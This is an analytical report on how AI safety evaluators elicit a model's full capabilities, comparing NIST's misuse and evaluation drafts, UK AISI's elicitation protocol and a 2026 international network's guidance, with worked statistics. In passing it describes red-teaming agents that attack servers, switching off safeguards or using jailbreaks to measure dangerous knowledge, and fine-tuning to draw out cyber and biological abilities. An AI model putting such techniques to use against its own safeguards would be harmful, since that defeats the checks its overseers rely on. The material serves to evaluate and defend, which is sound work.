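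Red teams often work on a safe substitute for the harmful task. The institute recommends that this proxy task be at least as easy as the real one, so that failure on the proxy suggests failure on the real task. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, points out that failure on the proxy is reassuring only if an attacker would have to succeed at it to cause the harm. An attacker with another route that the evaluators did not foresee can avoid the proxy task altogether, so evaluators need to understand the possible routes as well as attackers do.

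The institute does not suggest similar compensation for capability tests, where evaluators only have to account for the shortfall when they interpret the results. But an evaluator with little time for elicitation could use the same idea by giving the agent a hint about the server's weakness and seeing whether it can do the rest. The cyber appendix mentions varying how much the model knows about a vulnerability, but as a way to create easier and harder versions of a task.

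### Tools, retrieval and computing time

The two appendices contain the draft's most practical advice on elicitation. For chemical and biological tests, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving models the tools that human experts use, such as literature search and bioinformatics software. It cites joint pilot studies with its British counterpart, in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run Python code and use bioinformatics packages.

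The appendix lists three ways to strengthen a model for these tests. Evaluators can connect it to a retrieval system that finds relevant reference material, allow more computing time so that it reasons for longer or makes more attempts, and let it use tools and other external systems. The list omits fine-tuning, although the same appendix includes it among an attacker's possible skills. Recommendation 4 covers fine-tuning, but an evaluator working only from the appendix might overlook it.

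Tests can give different results with different tools and settings, so the institute advises developers to try several combinations before release and to err on the side of caution if the results conflict. It particularly wants them to avoid false negatives, in which a test wrongly suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The comparison with an attacker is easiest to make in uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. Researchers can recruit participants whose expertise matches the threat profile and give them as much time as the attacker would have. If they must fit a project of several weeks into a few hours, they can make the task smaller. The institute also suggests giving participants time to learn how to prompt the model and testing their skills at the start instead of relying on self-reports. The best performers deserve special attention,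 since a few very successful participants could indicate a serious risk even if the average improvement is small.

The cyber appendix cites METR's guidelines and describes a similar procedure, in which evaluators use a development set to choose the best scaffold. It adds that transcripts may show the agent trying to use programs that are not installed. Evaluators can install these in advance and tell the agent which tools it has.

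The same appendix suggests recording or controlling the cost of a test, partly to match what an attacker would be willing to pay. Extra money can buy longer reasoning, more tool use or more attempts, from which the evaluator takes the majority answer or, if success is easy to verify, the best result. Cost is one part of an attacker's effort that evaluators can measure fairly directly, but the attacker's ingenuity in designing a scaffold is much harder to price.

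Even a generous testing budget cannot reproduce what happens after release, when many attackers and security researchers start adapting the model. The institute says that better methods for estimating this effect are "still needed". Meanwhile, it suggests that developers use evidence to estimate later gains in capability, and that they assume larger gains for a model very different from its predecessors, because existing scaffolds may suit it badly.

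### How the second draft differs from the first

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) already compared evaluators with attackers, but it had only one recommendation on elicitation in capability tests and no appendices on particular kinds of misuse.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
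| Amount of elicitation | Test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | Maximise performance through prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means |
| Attacker's access in capability tests | The attacker has the weights and can add tools | Not specified |
| Evaluators' shortfall in effort | Explicitly account for the resulting uncertainty | Account for the shortfall when interpreting results |
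| Purpose of the red team | Verify that a well-resourced team fails before judging misuse unlikely | Evaluate whether a well-resourced team can succeed |
| Red team's remaining disadvantages | Account for them explicitly and consider compensating | Consider compensating |

The second draft recommends more elicitation and explains it much better, but it drops some of the first draft's stricter wording. Most importantly, it no longer assumes that the attacker has the model's weights. Under the first draft, even a developer that kept its weights private had to consider what a thief could do with them. Such a developer could now argue that no attacker in its threat profiles would be able to fine-tune the model, and leave fine-tuning out of its tests. That argument depends on how well the developer secures the weights, which the institute covers under a separate objective.

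According to a one-sentence summary on its website, METR commented on the first draft to ask for more guidance on elicitation and robust safeguards. The second draft expanded the elicitation guidance considerably, but many others had also commented on the first, so it is hard to tell how much METR influenced the change.

Other organisations were more concerned about how much evaluators can know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) wanted the guidance to be more explicit that evaluation and elicitation are highly uncertain and often inconclusive, which is a reason to be cautious about reassuring results. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) also stressed the limits of measurement, but it recommended labelling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking, which would reduce what developers have to do to follow the guidance.

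Several responses focused on who does the testing and under what conditions. CDT and Data & Society (2024), two nonprofits that work on technology and society, asked for subject experts and better-briefed red teams working in realistic settings. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also asked for more guidance on red teams, and recommended considering a model's "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities for action that its surroundings provide. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, asked for guidance on reproducible and third-party evaluations.

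In the second round of comments, CDT (2025) called the new draft a marked improvement. It asked the institute to encourage the use of independent experts in designing capability tests and in red teams, arguing that employees have a strong interest in the outcome. CDT did not discuss how much elicitation would be enough.

### What the draft leaves to the developer

The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives no minimum amount of elicitation, no rule for when to stop, and no method for calculating how much an attacker's additional effort would improve the result. METR's stopping rule, which uses five main causes of failure, may be arbitrary, but a reviewer can at least check whether the evaluator followed it.

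Errors in measuring capability can distort risk estimates. In one of the institute's examples, a model automates work that takes up 20% of a cyber attacker's time. The attacker can then carry out 25% more attacks in the same period, because 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Suppose better elicitation would have shown the model automating 50% of the work. The attacker could then carry out 100% more attacks, so the developer would have underestimated the added risk by a factor of four. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, but the example shows why an evaluator needs to estimate the shortfall, not just acknowledge it.

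The reply to this criticism is that the institute wrote voluntary guidance for very different developers and models. The institute presents its practices as examples that organisations can apply in a way "they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks". A fixed minimum might be excessive for a small developer with a weak model and inadequate for a leading company. It would also go out of date as elicitation methods improved. Schuett, Williams and colleagues also discussed proportionality in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, and asked NIST to specify which models the guidance covers.

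This is a good reason not to set one number of hours for everybody, but a weaker reason to leave out a method for choosing the number. A proportionate rule could require more elicitation for more dangerous abilities or better-funded attackers. Without such a rule, developers decide how much effort to put into elicitation, even when they would benefit from a low score. The draft suggests leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty, but the developer also chooses the size of that margin.

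### The draft's status in late 2026

NIST AI 800-1 appears never to have got past its second draft. The institute had cited Executive Order 14110 as one of its legal foundations, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out. NIST still updated its announcement on 4 February and kept accepting comments until 15 March.

Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, gives the status since then as "processing consultation". Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a company blog post updated in March 2026, describes the initiative as active, but only as of August 2025. Neither source shows whether NIST still intended, as of late 2026, to finish the document, so evaluators who use it should cite it as the January 2025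 draft.

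## The UK AI Security Institute: elicitation as a controlled experiment

NIST's draft on misuse leaves evaluators to work out how much an attacker's extra effort would improve a model's results. One way to do this is to add some elicitation, measure how much the score changes, and repeat. In July 2025, AISI published a structured protocol for doing this in a way that lets other people learn from the result. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says current methods are inconsistent and often fail to carry over to other models or tasks. When one team reports that a new prompt helped, a second team may not know whether it would help in their own tests, or even whether the prompt caused the improvement.

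AISI's Science of Evaluations team spent about two months standardising how the institute's researchers run elicitation experiments. The resulting checklist is meant to promote scientific rigour, spread knowledge within the institute, and build skill in designing prompts and scaffolds.

### A baseline, a pilot and one change at a time

AISI wants researchers to make their experiments rigorous by establishing an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study. Its public post names these steps without explaining them, but they are standard in experimental research. A hypothetical experiment can show what each one adds.

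Suppose an evaluator has 70 development tasks for testing an agent that attacks servers. A colleague proposes raising the agent's token limit and prompting it to write a plan before acting. The baseline is the agent without either change. If the modified agent succeeds in 41% of its runs, the evaluator needs the baseline score to know whether that is an improvement. The baseline also has to be fair. If it has a faulty tool description that makes every command fail, almost any version that fixes the fault will look like a large improvement.

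The evaluator then pilots the baseline with 20 runs on ten of the tasks. A configuration error prevents two of the servers from starting. This would have spoiled every later comparison, so the evaluator fixes the servers and repeats those runs. The agent succeeds in six of the 20 runs, or 30%, at an average cost of $3 a run.

The pilot also helps the evaluator decide how large the main experiment should be. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of runs needed for each version of the agent is about

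n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

Five runs on each of the 70 tasks gives 350 runs, which is close enough. Testing four versions would cost about $4,200. An evaluator who can't afford that could settle for detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, which takes about 90 runs per version. The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs on one task tend to end the same way. An evaluator who wants to learn how the agent would do on other servers would gain more from adding tasks than from repeating the same ones.

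The main experiment tests each change separately and then both together:

| Version of the agent | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 105 of 350 | 30% |
| Planning prompt only | 109 of 350 | 31% |
| Higher token limit only | 140 of 350 | 40% |
| Both changes | 144 of 350 | 41% |

An evaluator who had made both changes at once would have seen a gain of 11 percentage points and might have told colleagues to use the planning prompt. The separate tests suggest that nearly all of the gain came from changing the token limit. The prompt added four successes, which could easily be luck, since two equally good versions could differ by up to about seven points in an experiment of this size. Testing both changes together, as in the last row, is still worthwhile because a plan might help only if the agent has enough tokens left to carry it out, and testing each change alone would miss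 that.

The evaluator should choose how to analyse the results before seeing them. They might compare average success rates, as in the table, or count the tasks that each version solves at least once. The planning prompt could leave the average unchanged and still let the agent solve a few servers it had never solved before. Either measure is defensible, but an evaluator who calculates both and reports only the more favourable result will sometimes report an improvement that does not exist.

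AISI also expects researchers to follow ordinary machine learning practice by avoiding data leakage and allowing for systematic differences between the tasks they develop on and the tasks they test on. Data leakage occurs when information about the test tasks gets into the elicitation, for example through a worked example in the prompt taken from a test server. Systematic differences matter because gains on the development tasks may not carry over to the test tasks, for instance if every development server has a login page and most test servers don't.

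### Recording what did not work

The second aim is for researchers to learn from one another. AISI has them report both positive and negative results in consistent formats and shared documents. In the invented experiment, the evaluator would record that the planning prompt made no clear difference, so a colleague with the same idea could spend the money on something else.

A negative result may go out of date quickly, however. In September 2024, AISI's Friederike Grosse-Holz and Ole Jorgensen reported in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that the best elicitation for the institute's question-and-answer tests varied from one model to another. Some models responded particularly well to few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes solved examples, while others were sensitive to the temperature setting, which controls how varied a model's answers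 are. A record that a prompt failed is therefore much more useful if it names the model, the tasks and the settings. Without these details, a colleague might wrongly rule out the same prompt for a new model.

The sharing AISI describes here is internal. The public post contains no experimental results, so outsiders can copy the method but can't learn which techniques worked. But AISI says it wants common tools and places where evaluators can exchange practices and results responsibly. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of how to elicit a model's best cyberattacks would also help attackers.

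### Craft, and the parts that AISI has not settled

The third aim is what AISI calls "elicitation craftsmanship". The checklist gives guidance on writing prompts and building scaffolds. It covers finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the agent uses external tools properly, and trying every prompt technique that might improve performance, such as asking the model to reason step by step.

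AISI's "egregious" failures probably overlap with METR's "spurious" ones, though the post does not define "egregious." An agent that never calls its password-testing tool would presumably count as both. The important difference is that METR has rules for counting a repaired run on the final test, whereas AISI's summary is about improving the agent during the experiment.

However, trying every prompt technique conflicts with the first aim. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 useless prompts, each with a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the baseline by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one prompt looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The more prompts evaluators try, the more important it is to check the best one on new tasks.

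A safety test does not always require the evaluator to know which change helped. If an agent with six modifications can break into a well-defended server, the result matters even if four of them did not help. A sensible evaluator might therefore search freely on the development tasks, confirm the best agent on tasks not used in the search, and reserve one-change-at-a-time experiments for techniques others might want to reuse.

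AISI treats some elements of the protocol as evolving norms, particularly those that depend on intuition or creativity. The post does not list them, but they presumably belong mostly to this third aim. A working group coordinates their development as AISI's researchers gain experience. Treating these elements as norms seems reasonable, since a written rule about good prompts could be obsolete by the next model. But it also makes elicitation harder to audit, because a reviewer can check whether a baseline exists much more easily than judge whether the evaluator was imaginative enough.

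### Modelling attackers of different skill

AISI suggests using elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to what different malicious actors know and can afford. An evaluator with several versions of an agent can match each one to a type of attacker. The server evaluator might use the plain agent to represent an amateur and the most elaborate one to represent a professional group. If the plain agent succeeds in 12% of runs and the elaborate one in 41%, the gap is an estimate of how much the professionals' skill and money raise the success rate.

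This is more informative than NIST's comparison of effort alone, because it measures what the effort achieves. But it takes more work, and in 2024 AISI did not usually do it for question-and-answer tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen thought it would be ideal to repeat the elicitation for each kind of user, with only the tools and techniques that user could realistically have. In what they called a compromise, the team instead did it once, with as wide a range of techniques as possible, to estimate an upper bound for highly skilled users.

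Experts who imitate beginners by writing bad prompts on purpose may not make the mistakes that beginners make. In its early lessons post, AISI suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. This gives evaluators realistic opening questions, but a recording cannot show how the same person would have responded to a different model's answers.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, an undated overview of the institute's work, describes another approach for cyber tests, in which teams of AI and security specialists work with an agent to find the minimum human input it needs to complete a task. An agent that needs one hint from an expert is more useful to an amateur than one that needs constant direction. AISI found that these teams imitated sophisticated attackers better than its rapid automated tests, which often failed to elicit a model's full abilities.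 The agenda also says that future work may include ways to estimate the resources and expertise that various actors would need to match AISI's results.

### Forecasting later models

AISI also thinks that elicitation might help predict what future models will do using few resources, because today's best scaffold may get a current model to do what a later model will manage with little help. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen gave a related reason for estimating the upper bound, which is that tools now limited to experts may become widely available through ordinary chat products.

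AISI says only that the method shows promise, and its post gives no record of past forecasts. An evaluator could build one by recording a model's score with the best available elicitation, then testing its successor with the plain baseline agent. If the best version of the current agent scores 41% and the next model also scores about 41% without the improvements, the forecast was good. The method would still not predict when the next model would arrive.

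There is also reason to expect errors, because elicitation mostly brings out abilities a model already has, while a new model may have learned things its predecessor did not know. Better elicitation may fairly predict a successor's performance when an agent fails because it runs out of tokens. But if the agent does not understand the server's encryption, no prompt is likely to show how well a successor with that knowledge would do.

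AISI has other forecasting projects that do not depend on elicitation in this way. Its research agenda includes predicting a new model's results before testing it, based on the model's attributes and past evaluations. It is also exploring a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that draws on related tasks and models when data on any one of them is limited. In 2024, AISI recommended that evaluators give partial credit for unfinished tasks. If only retrieving the secret file counts, an agent that finds the login page and guesses a username scores zero, and its score doesn't show that it is getting closer.

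### How the advice developed

AISI made Inspect, its toolkit for running such experiments, open source in May 2024, more than a year before it published the protocol. According to the documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, an evaluation has a dataset of tasks, one or more solvers that produce the answers, and scorers that mark them. Elicitation happens in the solvers, which can change the prompt, have the model criticise its own work, or run it as an agent in a scaffold. An introductory example chains three solvers so that the model reasons step by step, answers, and then reviews its answer. An evaluator could test the effect of the review by removing it and leaving the dataset and scorer unchanged, which is the kind of controlled comparison the protocol later called for.

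Inspect also saves a log of each evaluation and lets a person attempt the same computing tasks for comparison. AISI's *Inspect AI*, an index to the documentation, adds that evaluators can limit the messages, tokens or seconds an agent may use. The software makes these choices easier to control and repeat, but the evaluator still has to make them, and a badly chosen token limit will produce the same misleading failure each time the evaluation is repeated.

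The 2024 post on question-and-answer tests covers models that write answers of roughly 100 to 400 words, not agents, but it already contains much of the later experimental approach. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen used separate questions for elicitation and for the final test. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they typically collected five answers to each question and averaged the grades. They also warned against treating elicitation as simple optimisation. An evaluator can get a score of 100% by putting the correct answers in the prompt, but that score doesn't measure how the model would handle new questions.

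In their tests, another language model marked the answers, which added a further source of error. If evaluators pick the best of several answers, they may select answers that the grader scores highly instead of correct ones. A grader that marks a weak model's answers accurately may also mark a stronger model's badly. When testing a new system, the team typically had human experts mark 50 of its answers for each evaluation and compared their marks with the grader's. An elicitation experiment needs a check like this, because a higher score may otherwise only reflect more grading mistakes.

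The early lessons post, also from 2024, extended the advice to agents. AISI extensively used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find hidden text on a target computer, like the secret file in the server example. AISI also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a motivated attacker might.

In the same post, AISI described preregistering its experiments, which meant writing and approving the methods, the scoring and a draft of the report before a developer gave it access to a model. The plan included a protocol for elicitation but left out the final prompts and settings, which researchers could choose only after working with the model. This prevents evaluators from making some changes to suit the results, without forcing them to use a prompt that the new model handles badly.

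AISI was less sure how to compare models fairly. If researchers spend two weeks adapting an agent to a new model and an afternoon adapting it to an old one, some of the apparent progress comes from their extra work. Giving both models identical prompts doesn't solve the problem, because those prompts may suit one model better. AISI did not settle how much effort each model should get when time is short.

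*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, gave more concrete guidance to people who wrote agent tasks for the institute. It told them to use Inspect's basic agent by default and to build a custom scaffold or tools if these would materially improve performance. Contributors had to run a leading model on the task and check the logs by hand for tool faults and other failures that might hold the model back. They also had to show that a person or a leading model could complete at least one example. The standard recommended asking an expert how they would do the task, since experts often have tools that make it much easier. An agent could appear less capable than it is if, for example, a server task leaves out the standard password-testing program.

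The 2025 protocol collected this experience in one checklist. In June 2026, AISI followed it with the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the computing systems behind its tests. The Playbook's five parts cover the evaluation software, the isolation of risky programs, connections to model providers, the platform on which researchers work, and the large-scale computing needed to run the biggest models with published weights.

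In the announcement, AISI says that its evaluation framework makes tests reproducible, comparable across providers and suitable for agents, but it does not discuss elicitation or how to choose a scaffold. The Playbook should still help smaller organisations, which otherwise have to build all of this before they can run a serious experiment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related risks, gave up its own evaluation software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. As more evaluators share tools, they can rerun one another's experiments more easily, though a fault in those tools could affect many of them at once.

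### No minimum effort, and no mention of fine-tuning

AISI's public post gives no minimum number of hours, prompts or scaffolds, and no rule for when to stop. Good experimental design helps to establish that a measured gain is real, but not whether another approach would have produced a much larger one. For example, a flawless experiment comparing two poor prompts would reliably show only which was better. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an article about AISI's work, explains that a pass rate alone does not show how much it would rise with further engineering.

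The 2024 posts come closer to a rule. AISI said it aimed to match its elicitation to the risk, with more specialised work if well-resourced attackers were a concern. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen spent more time when new techniques or tools had appeared, when the model came from an unfamiliar family, or when early results suggested it might beat the previous best. The last criterion has the same weakness as NIST's advice to start with tests that need few resources, since evaluators may never do further tests on a model they elicited poorly at first.

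AISI's 2024 system of three testing tiers had the same problem. The first tier was a set of automated tests that took a few days to run. If the results were worrying, the model went through one or two weeks of further testing with elicitation tailored to it and then, if necessary, several weeks of intensive work by experts. AISI recognised that the automated tests might produce false negatives and called this an open scientific question.

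The omission of fine-tuning is harder to interpret. In the protocol post, AISI lists prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise one another. It doesn't mention fine-tuning there or in the post's summary of the checklist. But AISI presents the list as examples, and its definition of elicitation covers methods that enhance a model's abilities after training, which could include fine-tuning.

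AISI regards fine-tuning as part of its own work. In 2024, it listed fine-tuning among its elicitation methods and said that outside evaluators needed access to developers' fine-tuning services and to a helpful-only version of the model. In its research agenda, AISI says that one of its teams, which tries to get the best possible performance from models, fine-tunes both open and proprietary models and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Some of this work requires access that developers do not give to everybody. An outside evaluator who tried only the techniques in the protocol post would therefore do less elicitation than AISI does.

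## The 2026 guidance: fit elicitation to the purpose of the test

Whether an evaluator has done too little elicitation depends on what they want to find out. A government assessing the most dangerous use of a model might need to know what a team of specialists could get from it after six months of work, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots does not. NIST AI 800-2 and the international network's July 2026 document both treat elicitation as something to match to the purpose of the test.

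The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes elicitation as a way to measure capabilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which it says is not always the upper limit. NIST's earlier draft on misuse, by contrast, tells developers to maximise performance, and METR wants as much elicitation as possible before the final test.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST makes performance optimisation, its term for elicitation, one of four principles for designing an evaluation protocol (the procedures for running and scoring a test). The other three are comparability (results should allow meaningful comparisons between models or over time), external validity (the test should resemble real use) and cost control. These principles can conflict. Tuning a prompt to one model may raise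 that model's score, but it also costs money and makes the score harder to compare with another model's.

The network adopts the other three principles and treats elicitation as a separate stage. NIST also seems to choose what to measure based on the test's purpose, since the Princeton researchers quote this from its draft: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

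### Comparing models and finding a model's limit

The network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator marks them. Evaluators should always mark every model with the same criteria and the same grader, because otherwise a difference in scores may only reflect a difference in strictness. However, how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the evaluator's goal.

This choice can change which model ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Two models take a chemistry benchmark with a shared prompt that tells them to reply with a single letter. Model A scores 62% and model B scores 55%. The evaluator then looks for the best prompt for each model and finds that B does much better when it can reason in writing before answering. With their own best prompts, A scores 65% and B scores 70%.

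Both results are correct. A company that wants to put a new model into an existing product without rewriting its prompts should probably choose A. An evaluator who wants to know the most that either model can do should report the second pair of scores because, as the network points out, testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about what it could do with a better one.

An evaluator can also compare models after equal effort, for example by trying ten prompts on each and reporting each model's best result. This is fairer to B than the shared prompt and still applies the same rule to both models. But ten prompts may be enough for a familiar model and too few for an unfamiliar one, and AISI had already left open how much effort each model should get.

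According to the network, evaluators who want to know how well a model will work in ordinary use still need elicitation, but only enough for the test to reflect how the model would perform in practice. For a customer service chatbot, that means prompts and conversations like those of real customers. An elaborate prompt that no customer would write could make the chatbot look better than it is.

The purpose also determines how to combine repeated attempts. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score is 70%. Its pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. An evaluator looking for the model's limit might report 99.8%, while a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised should care more about 17%.

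If the purpose of a test decides the amount of elicitation, a developer that wants a low score could say it was only measuring typical use, do very little elicitation, and later present the result as evidence that the model is safe. The network partly guards against this by having evaluators specify what they are measuring before they run the test and limit their later claims to that. It also considers preregistration best practice. Readers can then see that a score for typical use is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. However, neither the network's definition nor its list of practices gives evaluators a way to tell when they have reached the "relevant" level.

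### Changing the protocol and keeping a record

The network calls elicitation "fundamentally an experimental process". Evaluators can reword the instructions to remove ambiguity, change the format to suit the model, or adjust settings such as how long the model reasons. They can write new prompts themselves or have a language model generate and refine them.

Evaluators record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. They also list the settings they tried and discarded, and explain why they chose the final version. In the chemistry example, one entry might read: "Allowed written reasoning before the answer, because B often chose a letter that contradicted its own explanation. Score on the tuning questions rose from 54% to 69%." A reviewer who sees that the evaluator tried 30 prompts on B and two on A would reasonably doubt the comparison.

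Evaluators may also need to revise the marking scheme for open-ended questions, because early answers can reveal correct responses that nobody expected. Revising it partway through could mean that models are not all marked the same way, so an evaluator who improves the scheme after seeing model B's answers should mark model A's answers again with the new version.

### Splitting a benchmark of 100 questions

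Where possible, the network wants evaluators to divide a benchmark three ways, adding a small exploratory set to the usual development and test sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's answers;
- a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, for choosing between prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set with 20–30% of the items, which the evaluator uses only after tuning is complete.

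No item should appear in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. If a benchmark comes without a split, they make their own and explain how they divided the items.

With 100 questions, an evaluator could use five for exploration, 70 for tuning and 25 for the final score. Choosing the questions at random within each subject would keep the hardest ones from all ending up in one set. Questions that share a passage or diagram should stay together, since a prompt tuned on one of them may help with the others. It is also best to split the questions early, because the network recommends inspecting test items by hand when choosing a benchmark, and an evaluator who has read all 100 already knows something about the 25 that should stay unseen.

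Keeping those 25 aside helps the evaluator avoid mistaking luck for a better prompt. An evaluator might try ten equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%. On 70 questions, chance typically moves a score about six percentage points up or down. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average about 69%, and the evaluator would report a nine-point gain that does not exist. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones right, so the error would usually be smaller in practice, but the evaluator would still pick the luckiest prompt. On the evaluation set, that prompt would again average 60%.

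The final score will not be very precise, though. If the model answers 15 of the 25 questions correctly, it scores 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 80%. With 60 correct answers out of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 70%. A model that scored 72% on the 25 questions would have answered only three more correctly, which is weak evidence that it is better.

The network advises evaluators to run each question several times, but how much this helps depends on the model. If the model always gets the same 15 questions right, five attempts at each question give no more information than one about how it would do on new questions. If it has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every question, 125 attempts are as informative as 125 different questions, and the interval shrinks to about nine points either side. Most models are probably somewhere between these two cases.

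NIST AI 800-3, a separate publication, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from a broader measure of its performance. It uses data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to illustrate generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences between questions. NIST found that in many cases this method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It can help an evaluator learn more from a 25-question test, but it can't replace the information that 75 more questions would add.

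The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items is usually what matters. Evaluators with a very large benchmark would not need 70% of it for tuning. The percentages may also be wrong for a small benchmark if there is little to tune. An evaluator comparing two models with one fixed prompt could keep 90 or more of the 100 questions for the final score. One choosing between three prompts might use 35 for tuning and 60 for the final score, which would reduce the margin of error from about 19 points to 12 but risk choosing the wrong prompt. The network's 70–80% makes most sense when an evaluator is searching widely for the best a model can do.

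The network suggests using the five-question exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, in case a hosting fault has weakened the model. But five questions can reveal only gross faults. If bad hosting had cut a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%, the model would still get at least three of the five right about 32% of the time. The 70 tuning questions would give a much better check without spoiling the final test.

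A split also doesn't help if a public benchmark was in the model's training data, because the model has then seen the evaluation questions too. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

### Choosing and justifying the settings

The network expects evaluators to document their main settings and, for most of them, to explain the choice. It generally does not say which settings to use for which purpose. One reasonable set of choices would be:

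| Setting | Comparing models under equal conditions | Finding the most one model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same wording for every model | The best wording found for this model |
| Sampling parameters | The same values where the models allow it | The values that did best on the tuning set |
| Reasoning effort | The same allowance of tokens or money | The highest affordable, with lower levels for comparison |
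| Provider | One that serves all the models, if possible | One that serves the full model with its longest context |
| Safeguards | As ordinary users would find them | Switched off, if the developer allows it |
| Combining attempts | Average over several attempts | pass@k, if an attacker could recognise a success |

The sampling parameters control how the model picks each token. Besides temperature, they include top-k, which restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At a temperature of zero, the model should always take the most likely token, but the network warns that answers can still vary between runs, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

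Reasoning effort is how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort generally improves performance and costs more, though the network notes that the tradeoff varies by subject and can be especially marked in advanced mathematics. Equal conditions are hard to define because two developers' "high" settings may use very different numbers of tokens, so an evaluator who sets both models to "high" may match only the labels. Matching the cost would be fairer to a buyer on a fixed budget.

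The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Providers of the same model with published weights may allow different context lengths or use quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. According to the network, the same model can have materially different capabilities at different providers. If an evaluator tests A at one company and B at another, a difference in the results may come from the companies rather than the models. Evaluators who run a model on their own machines face a similar risk from software bugs and wrongly formatted inputs.

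The two purposes call for different treatment of safeguards. If a model refuses 15 of the 100 chemistry questions, it can't score more than 85%, however much chemistry it knows. A buyer may want those refusals to count, because employees would run into them too. An evaluator measuring dangerous knowledge would look for a helpful-only model or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards. The network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, any jailbreaks they used, and the effects of those jailbreaks. It says no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals, and suggests checking the logs for them.

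### Comments on NIST's draft

NIST accepted comments on NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version. The network still referred readers to the initial public draft when it published its own advice in July. NIST said that it did not plan to publish the comments, so the only public ones are those that commenters released themselves.

The Princeton researchers argued that NIST should add reliability as a fifth design principle. They had tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures of reliability. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers described the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks.

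The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Tuning a prompt means choosing the wording that works best, so if small changes matter this much, the tuned score may be a fair estimate of the model's limit but a poor guide to what users will get with their own words. The researchers recommend testing several equivalent wordings and reporting how the results change.

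They also objected that NIST presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They ran every task five times in their own study. Two agents can both average 70% even if one always fails the same 30% of tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can study the first agent's failures and try to fix them.

This argument supports repeated runs in nearly any evaluation of agents, but it is weaker support for making reliability a principle of every protocol. If a single successful attack on a server could do serious harm, an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know whether the agent can ever succeed, and frequent failures are only slightly reassuring. Reliability seems to fit better as one of the purposes an evaluator can choose, which the Princeton researchers also proposed.

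The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praised the draft's treatment of agents. The organisation, which wants independent certification of how AI agents behave, reported that NIST treats the scaffold as a setting in the protocol. NIST also covers limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and conditions for stopping an open-ended task. If the scaffold is a setting, the evaluator has to choose, as with a prompt, whether to give every model the same one or give each model the one that suits it best.

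The Box Commons criticised NIST for treating evaluation as a one-time event and not advising when to repeat it, although models and scaffolds keep changing. Repeating a test matters more when its purpose is to estimate the most a model can do, because that estimate may be too low as soon as somebody releases a better scaffold. A comparison of two particular versions with one scaffold remains accurate as a record of that test.

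### What the network leaves out

The network covers only existing tests with automatic marking. It says that many of its practices also suit agents, but it leaves agents out because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox setup. The three-way split shows why agents need separate advice. A set of 20 server tasks might be split into two for exploration, 14 for tuning and four for the final score, so one more success would raise that score by 25 percentage points.

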